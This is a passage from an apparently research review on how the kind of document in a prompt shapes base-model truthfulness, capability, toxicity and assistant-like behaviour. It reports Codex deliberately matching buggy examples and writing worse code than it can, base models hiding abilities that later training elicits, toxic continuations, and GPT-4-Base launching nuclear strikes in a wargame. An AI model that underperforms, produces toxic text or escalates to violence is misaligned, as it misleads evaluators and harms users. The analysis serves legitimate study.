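With consistent groups, the network correctly predicted true answers about a fourth operation from an agent who had been truthful about the other three, and false answers from one who had been untruthful about them. Without such groups, it predicted false answers even from the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about the fourth operation.

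In the version with consistent groups, Joshi and colleagues also probed the network's activations for the answers themselves. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever type of agent came first. The network seems to compute both answers and then output one of them. If large base models work in the same way, a false answer in an unreliable-looking document wouldn't show that the model lacks the true one.

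But the synthetic result may not carry over to real text. Every equation names its agent, whereas a real model has to infer the source from the text. True and false answers are also equally hard to compute, and truthful agents agree on nearly everything, which may not hold in real text. The researchers also decided at random which meaning of an operation to call true, so truth in this setting is whatever one group of agents agrees on, and swapping the labels would change nothing. The experiment shows that a network can learn which agents belong together, but not that it can tell an accurate group from one that is consistently wrong. The features that mark a real "truthful persona" may only mark text that sounds true, and whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true might change during training.

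### Learning which sources to trust

The kind of document might affect how much a model learns from a text during training, as well as which answer a prefix brings out later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a base model, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

One experiment replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a model on two kinds of text. Definitions link an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and start with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Separate questions and answers give facts about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. These answers always fit the person named in a definition with the first tag, and never fit the person named in one with the second. The model can therefore learn that the first tag marks a reliable source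 and the second an unreliable one.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, and then asked it about those aliases. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict both types of definition about equally well. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It disappeared when the tags in the first stage were unrelated to reliability, and it grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about one billion parameters.

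The researchers also gave some new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the other results, and the researchers can't explain it. The model may have mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

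This experiment measures what a model learns, so it tells us more about ignorance than about imitation. If the same thing happens in ordinary pretraining, a model might not learn a fact well when it appears only on disreputable sites, and would then get it wrong in every genre. Nobody has shown this yet. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data and name real training text as the obvious next step.

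### The same facts in different documents

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) is mainly about a method for training models to treat any statement inside a special marker in the prompt as true. The training documents came in six registers, such as journalistic, casual and technical, but Sutradhar and Roger report no results by register. Rewriting the false statements in the prompt as news articles and policy documents at first reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B acted on a statement without citing the prompt from 0.77 to about 0.4. After further training to discourage such citations, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format. They also remark that a narrative style makes models more likely to act on a false fact, but give no figures. All their reported results are for chat models. One side experiment started from a base model, but they do not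 report its results separately.

Gao and colleagues ran the closest test of this so far on a base model. Their model, trained on documents labelled with their web addresses, scored slightly lower on quizzes when the prompt began with 4chan's address. But the quizzes measured only how many answers were right, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model was imitating falsehoods.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports a much larger effect of genre in a reading task. Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about a document that contained the answer. They were right 70% to 85% of the time when the document was an encyclopedia entry and 37% to 62% when it consisted of social media posts. The gap could simply mean that a fact is harder to find among dozens of posts.

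*FictionalQA* (2025) presents the same invented events as news, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and blogs. *The SMeL Test* (2025) provides invented facts in the style of Britannica, Wikipedia, Reddit and 4chan. Researchers could use either to compare genres with the facts held constant. But models can't have learned popular misconceptions about invented events, so neither would show whether a forum setting makes a model more likely to repeat a real one, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

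A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how truthfully a base model continues fiction, forum threads and reference works containing the same real-world facts. Such a study would need many prefixes per genre. It would also need some questions that have no popular wrong answer, to estimate how often the model doesn't know the answer. In fiction, it would have to score the narrator separately from the characters, because otherwise a character's lies would count as evidence that the model is less truthful.

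## Does the kind of document change how capable a base model looks?

Yes, a base model can score far lower on the same questions when they appear in a different kind of document. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when researchers gave it only the questions. It averaged 0.0% when they put the same questions inside a script for a conversation with an AI assistant. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the lower score can't be due to a lack of mathematical ability.

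### Why a good predictor makes mistakes

Most people who write programs or play chess are not experts, and the training text includes their mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position strong players find the best move 90% of the time and beginners find it 20% of the time. Even if a model can compute the best move, its average cross-entropy loss on this position in beginners' games would be 1.86 nats if it gave that move a probability of 90%, compared with 0.50 if it gave it 20% (counting all the other moves as one). Training therefore favours a model that plays like a beginner when the game looks like a beginner's, so the model's score in such a game is only a lower limit on how well it can play.

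The effect should be weaker at low temperatures. Beginners make many different mistakes, so the best move may still be the most common one. A program that always picks the most likely move would then play better than the beginners it imitates, except where most of them make the same mistake.

### Player skill inside a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model tracks the players' skill. He trained small networks from scratch to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules of chess. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

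Karvonen then trained a linear probe on the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network, so part of the signal is easy to read from the moves themselves. The network's estimate also seems fairly coarse, since a probe predicting the exact rating was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

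To test whether the estimate affects play, he took the network's average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this skill direction to the network's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. In half of the tests, each game began with 20 random moves.

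| Win rate of the larger network (a draw counts as half) | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network's win rate dropped in these games, and adding the skill direction recovered about half of the drop, so the network had been playing worse than it could. The rest of the drop may have occurred because the games were harder to play, since random moves lead to positions unlike those in the training games.

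In normal games, the same change added less than three points. Karvonen thinks the network was already playing about as well as it could, because the average player in its training data, rated 1690, was better than it was. If so, signs of a skilled author can only bring out ability the model already has.

Karvonen tried several settings and reports the best, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Chess records are also much simpler than forum threads. Chess skill is a single quantity with an official rating, but a model of ordinary text has to learn which abilities go together, since someone who spells badly may be excellent at algebra. Even a good chess score can be misleading. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a 25-million-parameter network, trained only on chess puzzles, that beat recent chess-trained language models at beginner-level puzzles. The paper attributes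 this to pattern-matching rather than a deeper understanding of the game.

### Buggy code in the prefix

The best-known experiment on real documents uses code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by further training GPT models on public code. Codex still only predicts the next token, so it counts as a base model here.

The researchers took 158 short programming tasks, each with a written description and automatic tests. For 30 of the tasks, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of the buggy solutions is supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the planet further from the Sun comes first. Before each task, they placed three other tasks with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or nothing. They sampled programs from Codex at a temperature of 0.2.

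Codex wrote worse programs when the example solutions in its prompt were buggy than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. The paper charts this gap but doesn't state its size in the text. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. In some runs, the researchers added a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little.

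Comparing correct and buggy examples is a good test because both sets have the same layout and much the same kind of examples. The bugs are also hard to copy directly, since a mistake about planets has no exact counterpart in a function that counts vowels. Codex could still have picked up a type of mistake, such as stopping a loop one step early, without inferring anything about the author. Another objection is that code with such bugs is so unusual that it just confuses the model. The researchers reply that public code is full of bugs like these, which seems reasonable.

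They regard the result as a failure of alignment, because Codex could write better code and the user would want it to. Their evidence that it could is that it wrote better code after correct examples. Their argument also requires that Codex can tell when a user wants correct code. They assume a little further training would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code, but they didn't test this.

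The growing gap is consistent with larger models being better at noticing subtle bugs, and the researchers predicted that it would persist or get worse with scale. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that base models generally can write high-quality code but often don't because it isn't always the most probable continuation. They give no measurements, so their claim doesn't show how large the gap is in current models.

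### The same mathematics questions in four layouts

The mathematics scores at the start of this section come from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two base models the same questions in four formats. The first was the standard method, which puts four solved examples before the question. The second was the template DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. It describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons between one pair of tags and answers between another. The third was Alibaba's own chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step. The fourth was the question alone.

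| Prefix | 1.5B model, average of five tests | 7B model, average of five tests | 7B model on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

(One of the five scores behind the 38.2% looks like a misprint. If it isn't, the average is 34.2%.)

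The bare question worked best, which is surprising because an ordinary base model might well continue a question with more questions. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions and had a chat model judge whether each response tried to answer the question. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every bare question. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer the fewest, and both it and Llama tried more often with DeepSeek's template. The same template can therefore make one model look less capable and another look more capable.

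Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained its models on questions followed directly by answers. A bare question would then be a familiar opening for these models. This is plausible, since Alibaba used question-and-answer data from chat models in pretraining, but Liu and colleagues haven't confirmed it.

The choice of template also affects how much later training seems to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they reach the correct answer. With suitable training questions, the model reached about 40% with DeepSeek's template, with Alibaba's and with none. Before training, it had scored about 32 points lower with DeepSeek's template but only about 7 points lower with no template, so most of the larger gain was ability that DeepSeek's template had hidden.

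### Four causes of a lower score

A base model can score lower in one kind of document than in another for at least four reasons other than a lack of ability, and each reason has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring program can't find the answer | A person grades the same continuations | The score rises although the text is the same |
| The document leaves no room for reasoning | Allow the same amount of written working in both documents | The gap closes |
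| The format is unfamiliar | Add examples in the same layout on an unrelated subject | The gap shrinks with each example, even if their answers are wrong |
| The model predicts a weak author | Keep the layout and length, and change only the signs of the author's skill | The score follows those signs |

The first test takes the least compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything new. It would have caught most of the problem in the trial run of Olmo 3, where special tokens in the answers broke the software that reads them. A similar problem could at least partly explain Liu and colleagues' score of zero. The score alone doesn't show whether the model wrote nonsense or wrote correct answers in the wrong place.

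Room to write out reasoning matters because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. When it writes out intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. A textbook that multiplies 347 by 28 might write 6,940 and 2,776 before it gives 9,716, whereas a forum reply probably just states a number. A model that continues the forum thread would have to calculate the answer without writing any intermediate steps. Researchers should also test irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether the working itself helps or only the extra tokens do.

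Willison (2024) describes experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model rather than a base model, to play chess much better. Dynomight included three examples of valid moves and had the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. The repetition adds no information about the game, but it may help the model reconstruct the position.

An unfamiliar format seems to matter less for larger models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares reading models' probabilities directly with prompting them as ways to test what they know about languages. For the base versions of Google's Gemma 3, in the languages with the most resources, reading probabilities gave higher accuracy than prompting, by 0.473 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.070 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

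An unfamiliar format is easy to confuse with a weak predicted author because a correctly solved example both shows the model the layout and gives evidence that the author is competent. A test for format should therefore include examples with wrong answers, which show the layout equally well. The Codex experiment compared correct and buggy examples in this way, so the gap between them is hard to attribute to layout. With access to the model's activations, researchers could also look for a skill direction like Karvonen's and add it without changing the prefix.

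A document can lower a base model's score for several reasons at once. Replies in a forum thread are short, informal and often wrong, so a model could score low there because it has too little room to work out the answer, because answers are stated in an unfamiliar way, and because it is predicting an author who is likely to be wrong.

A model that scores badly in every document may still have the ability being tested. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out that people have brought out unsuspected abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. Activations can also contain information that is missing from a model's answers. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B classified queries by the capabilities needed to answer them. Probes on its activations got all three parts of the classification right for 94.0% of queries, compared with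 68.0% for the model's written answers after four examples. However, probes are trained on labelled data, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

### Does post-training add new abilities?

Post-trained models usually score much higher than their base models. If post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, which researchers call elicitation, then the base model's scores understate what it can do. Those scores are more accurate if post-training teaches new abilities.

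Marks and colleagues describe elicitation as a common view among AI developers, but say the extent to which it is true is very poorly understood. They cite one finding for it and one against. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are not common in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training can't easily add what the base model lacks. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models appear to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

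These findings don't really contradict each other, since the first shows that some new skills are hard to teach and the second shows that others can be taught. Neither shows how much of the improvement in an ordinary chatbot comes from new skills.

The training method probably matters. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. Liu and colleagues found that it barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that is weak at mathematics, until they had trained the model further on mathematical text. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a range of base models, concludes that the gains are "not merely reranking", meaning that the training does more than favour the better answers among those the model could already produce.

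A model can learn skills it lacks from worked examples. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reports that models with 28 million and 125 million parameters learned the rules of chess from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 48.1% on chess puzzles with the help of explanations based on an expert chess system. The paper presents chess as a domain where language models are too weak for reinforcement learning to work without such help.

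Other results favour elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't hold much of a new skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for that part of the gain.

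Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They add up how much worse the model does on each training answer, just before it learns from it, than the finished model does on new questions:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the penalty on the $i$-th training answer and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average penalty. Suppose two models both start with a penalty of 2.0 per answer and end at 0.2. One reaches 0.2 after three examples, so its total is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, so its total is about 9,000. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it.

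*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and tasks. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes only a single example. The measured amount depends on the training method and can include information about the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from learning the task. Despite these limits, testers can try training a base model that scores badly in every document. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement on new questions, the low scores were misleading, but if the improvement takes thousands, the model probably lacked the ability.

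## When do base models write toxic or violent text?

Base models write toxic text most often after a prefix that is already toxic, but they sometimes do so after a non-toxic prefix or none at all. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, wrote 25 short continuations of each prefix. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of toxic prefixes and 48% of non-toxic ones. With no prefix, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33%.

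### Half a sentence from the web

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) obtained these figures in *RealToxicityPrompts*, the founding study of the subject. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as the prefix.

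Their main measure is expected maximum toxicity. For each prefix, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and kept the highest toxicity score, then averaged these maximums over all prefixes. The result is how toxic the worst of 25 continuations would typically be, so it rises with the number sampled. For GPT-2 with no prefix, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prefix | Expected maximum, toxic prefix | At least one toxic, non-toxic prefix | At least one toxic, toxic prefix |
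|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web code | 0.52 | 0.73 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.49 | 0.71 | 44% | 82% |

These percentages correspond to much lower rates per continuation. If every non-toxic prefix gave GPT-2 the same chance $p$ of a toxic continuation, then

$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.48$$

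and $p$ is about 2.6%. Prefixes differ, which makes the true average somewhat higher. With no prefix, the same calculation gives 1.6%.

Many of the non-toxic prefixes also come from toxic sentences. Half of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prefixes, which are the first halves of those sentences, were. So at least a third of the non-toxic prefixes begin a sentence that its human author ended with toxic text, and a good predictor should sometimes continue them with toxic text too.

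GPT-1 probably has the highest scores because it was trained on about 7,000 books. Perspective flagged 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from those books and 4.3% of the web documents used to train GPT-2, though sentences and whole documents aren't strictly comparable.

### Words, topic or source?

A toxic prefix differs from a neutral one in its words, its topic and usually its source, so comparing how toxic their continuations are reveals little about the effect of genre. Some of the difference in toxicity probably comes from the model copying language in the prefix. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 generated more swearing after prefixes that contained more swearing, although the correlation was weak (0.17).

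A single harmless phrase can also lead to toxic text. All the models sometimes completed "So, I'm starting to think she's full" with the obvious vulgar idiom. Other harmless prefixes that led every model to highly toxic text contained an opening quotation mark. This might be a small genre effect, because a quotation mark introduces a new speaker, who may be much ruder than the author.

CTRL, the model trained with a code for each source, allows a cleaner comparison. Gehman and colleagues ran it with its code for web pages and with its code for Wikipedia (CTRL-WIKI). CTRL-WIKI had a significantly lower expected maximum toxicity when the code was the whole prefix, but most of the difference disappeared when half a sentence followed the code.

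Gehman and colleagues found this surprising, and at one point they describe CTRL-WIKI as trained only on Wikipedia. But their appendix describes a single model that was trained on many sources and uses the control code to select among them. If the appendix is right, the result is what we would expect from Bayes' rule, because the half-sentence in the prompt is also evidence about the source. A crude remark from a page shared on Reddit is strong evidence that the text didn't come from Wikipedia.

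Gao and colleagues' finding that prompting with Wikipedia's web address reduced toxicity fits this result. They measured toxicity with Detoxify instead of Perspective, so the effect doesn't depend on Perspective's quirks.

Neither experiment separates source from topic. An encyclopedia label makes articles about subjects such as villages and beetles more likely, and these subjects seldom attract insults. A better test would present one heated subject, such as a divorce, as an encyclopedia entry, a forum thread and a short story, using prefixes with equally low toxicity scores.

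### Newer base models

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested more recent models, though still from 2022 to 2024. It used two sets of prefixes from an existing benchmark, one likely to elicit toxic text and one not, and scored the output with Perspective.

| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic set | Toxicity probability, toxic set |
|---|---|---|
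| Gemma 7B | 20.9% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The "Instruct" versions are post-trained, which reduced toxic output a lot after non-toxic prefixes but much less after toxic ones. The three base models are very similar, even though they come from different companies.

These percentages are probably the share of prefixes with at least one toxic continuation. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because they give Llama's highest score on the toxic set as 0.84 and an average can't exceed the maximum. The percentages don't show that newer base models are less toxic than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was tested on a different selection of prefixes.

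There is little evidence on the latest base models. A recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), still used GPT-2, partly because it takes little compute to run. Comparisons with old results will also become harder, because Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, will close after 31 December 2026, according to its website. *TriEval* (2026) points out that the scorer could already change between versions, and uses a language model as the judge instead.

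### Nuclear strikes in a wargame

A model can also choose violent actions without using rude language. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested language models by having each one control all eight imaginary nations in a 14-day simulation. Each day, the model received a briefing and had to reply in a fixed, machine-readable format, giving its private reasoning first, then up to three actions and any number of messages. The 27 available actions ranged from waiting and peace talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next day's briefing.

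The researchers tested four chat models and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios. The table gives results for the neutral scenario, which starts without an attack. The escalation score adds up each nation's actions for the day, with weights from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
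|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |

Nuclear strikes made up over 30 times as large a share of GPT-4-Base's actions as of any chat model's, but GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher escalation score. GPT-3.5 took more actions than GPT-4-Base and got most of its score from posturing and non-violent escalation. Violent and nuclear actions contributed about 3.5 of GPT-3.5's 21 points, compared with about 15 of GPT-4-Base's 19.

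Two of the 27 actions are nuclear attacks, so random choice would produce one 7.4% of the time. GPT-4-Base's rate was 7.1%, though the comparison is rough because a nation has to acquire nuclear weapons before it can use them. Rivera and colleagues also note that GPT-4-Base spread its choices much more evenly than the other models. The result may therefore reflect choices that depended little on the severity of the actions, rather than a preference for nuclear war.

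Some of GPT-4-Base's private reasoning reads like another genre. One entry is the opening text of *Star Wars*, another is addressed to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*, and a third repeats the instructions for the reasoning field. But the actions after these entries were mostly peaceful, such as the peace negotiations and defence agreement that followed the *Star Wars* text, so switching to fiction doesn't explain the nuclear strikes.

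The model's stated reasons for nuclear attacks were in plainer language. One ended "We have it! Let's use it." Another was "I just want to have peace in the world." Rivera and colleagues warn that such statements probably don't reveal why the model chose the action.

The researchers also urge caution about comparing GPT-4-Base with the chat models, and report its results separately. They expected it to give less precise answers and show less care for safety, because it had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. It also received a shorter briefing, without the list of past actions, because its context window was smaller. The gap between it and the chat models therefore reflects both its weaker grasp of the task and any tendency to violence it has.

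The prompt might also matter. Its list of moves and resource scores makes it look rather like the rules of a strategy game, in which nuclear weapons are just another move. Rivera and colleagues tested several changes to the prompt, including a statement that the scenario was only a simulation, but they didn't test these on GPT-4-Base. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4-Base would launch fewer strikes if the same crisis were written as a diplomatic history.

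### Adding a toxic forum to the training text

Removing toxic text from the training data can make a base model less toxic, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that it can also make the model harder to control later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

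They then tried to reduce toxicity in two main ways. One was to add to the prefix an instruction to be respectful. The other was steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes. They found the 30 attention heads (small components of the network) whose activations best separated toxic from non-toxic text, and shifted those activations in the non-toxic direction.

The table compares average Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the model trained without 4chan data and the one trained with 10% 4chan data. ToxiGen is a set of harmless statements and of hateful statements about 13 demographic groups.

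| Treatment | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prefix | 31.0 | 24.8 | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the model that had never seen the forum. With either treatment, it was less toxic. Weak steering barely affected its general ability to predict text, with the loss rising from 2.62 to 2.65, but strong steering raised the loss to 3.23. The benefit was greatest when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

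Li and colleagues think a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so that steering interferes less with everything else. Linear classifiers did detect toxicity slightly better in the activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan data.

The instruction's effect is the most relevant result here because only the prefix changed. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction nearly halved the toxicity score of the model trained with 4chan data but barely changed the score of the model trained without it. This makes sense if a prefix works by selecting a source, since there is more to select between when a model is trained on two very different sources.

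However, all the added toxic text came from 4chan, so the models could have learned to separate that forum from the rest of the web rather than toxic text from harmless text. Toxicity spread across novels, news comments and song lyrics might be harder to isolate. The models were also small, and each mixture had only two training runs.

### When the scorer misreads the genre

Nearly all of these toxicity figures depend on Perspective, a scorer trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Gehman and colleagues used it to measure text by GPT-2, but it was less reliable on that text than on web documents. They agreed with its judgements on 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, compared with 88% of 100 web documents.

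Dialect is one source of error. Perspective gave higher scores to text that was more likely to be in African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 for the prefixes and 0.21 for their original continuations. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but Gehman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that toxicity detectors overestimate toxicity in this dialect, and in harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man". A model could therefore appear more toxic only because a prefix led it to write in this dialect.

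Scorers also fail to distinguish using an insult from mentioning one. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of a moderator who reports deleting a comment that called some group dumb. The same mistake seems to explain why one of CTRL-WIKI's texts counts as "toxic", with a score of 0.72. The text reads like an encyclopedia article about a television episode and quotes a reviewer's rude word for a character.

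The effect of quoted language on toxicity estimates varies. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies that argued against hate speech online. Removing quoted passages and replacing slurs with "person" barely changed the toxicity estimates, so the replies themselves were mostly rude. News reports and court records, which quote far more, could give a different result.

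In fiction, an insult may show that a character is cruel. In one of the book sentences that Perspective flagged, a man shouts abuse at a rival. Another describes a rapist's expression without insulting anyone. Whether such text should count as toxic depends on the purpose of the test. The developer of a writing tool for children would want to know about both passages, but neither is evidence that the model is hostile to its user.

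These errors matter most in comparisons between genres. Suppose 2% of continuations are truly toxic in both news and fiction, and the scorer catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless news and 8% of harmless fiction, the measured rates will be 2.6% for news and 9.4% for fiction, making fiction look almost four times as toxic. Researchers can correct for this by having people label a sample of continuations from each genre, since an error rate measured on news comments may be badly wrong for novels.

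## What changes when the text looks like a conversation with an AI assistant?

Even without post-training, a base model behaves much more like a chatbot when its prefix is formatted as a conversation with one. It is more likely to answer a question than to add further questions, its tone becomes polite, and it refuses some harmful requests. Chatbots generate text in much the same way. Anthropic describes how developers build an assistant by having a language model complete the assistant's turns in a dialogue with a user.

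### Prompting a base model into an assistant

Without a prefix that frames the text as a conversation with an AI assistant, base models make poor assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background, or answers badly. Most of these are reasonable ways to continue a document that contains a question.

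The fourteen sample conversations that Marks and colleagues describe come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). Two of the researchers wrote them, about 4,600 words in all, before they had any tests to tune the conversations for. In each one, the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The program stops when the model writes the label "Human:", because that label begins the user's next turn.

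None of the fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, but models were better at preferring the less harmful of two responses when the conversations were in the prefix. That test had only about 50 items, but toxicity also improved. Without the conversations, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, while with the conversations they appeared to write less.

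The assistant refuses to do harm even though the prefix never displays that trait. This is some evidence that models infer a source rather than copy the surface of the prefix, but it isn't decisive. Polite text is usually followed by more polite text, and a model could learn that pattern without inferring a character. The conversations made small models worse at writing code but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters slightly better at it. Askell and colleagues warn that a prompted model may only imitate an honest assistant, for example by implying that it can book a flight.

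Lin and colleagues used a much shorter prefix of about 670 words. It opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from Llama 2's chat version, followed by three requests with carefully styled answers. One request is about renewable energy. Another asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the sample answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

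GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the responses to 200 harmful or provocative ones. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model and prefix | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, a few plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B base, description and three styled examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
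| Llama 2 70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base, description and one styled example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 70B base, description and three styled examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The plain examples show the model the layout of a request and an answer just as well as the styled ones do, yet they barely raised the safety score. So the layout gets the model to answer, but safe answers need some indication of what sort of assistant is speaking. The only example in the 70B test is the one about renewable energy, so the model had no careful reply to copy. Its safe answers must have come mostly from the description, which mentions harmlessness and the option of refusing.

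The styled answers imitate ChatGPT, and the graders were ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may well score their own style higher. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judgements in 87.8% of paired comparisons, so the preference isn't unique to these models, though people may also like the style for its own sake.

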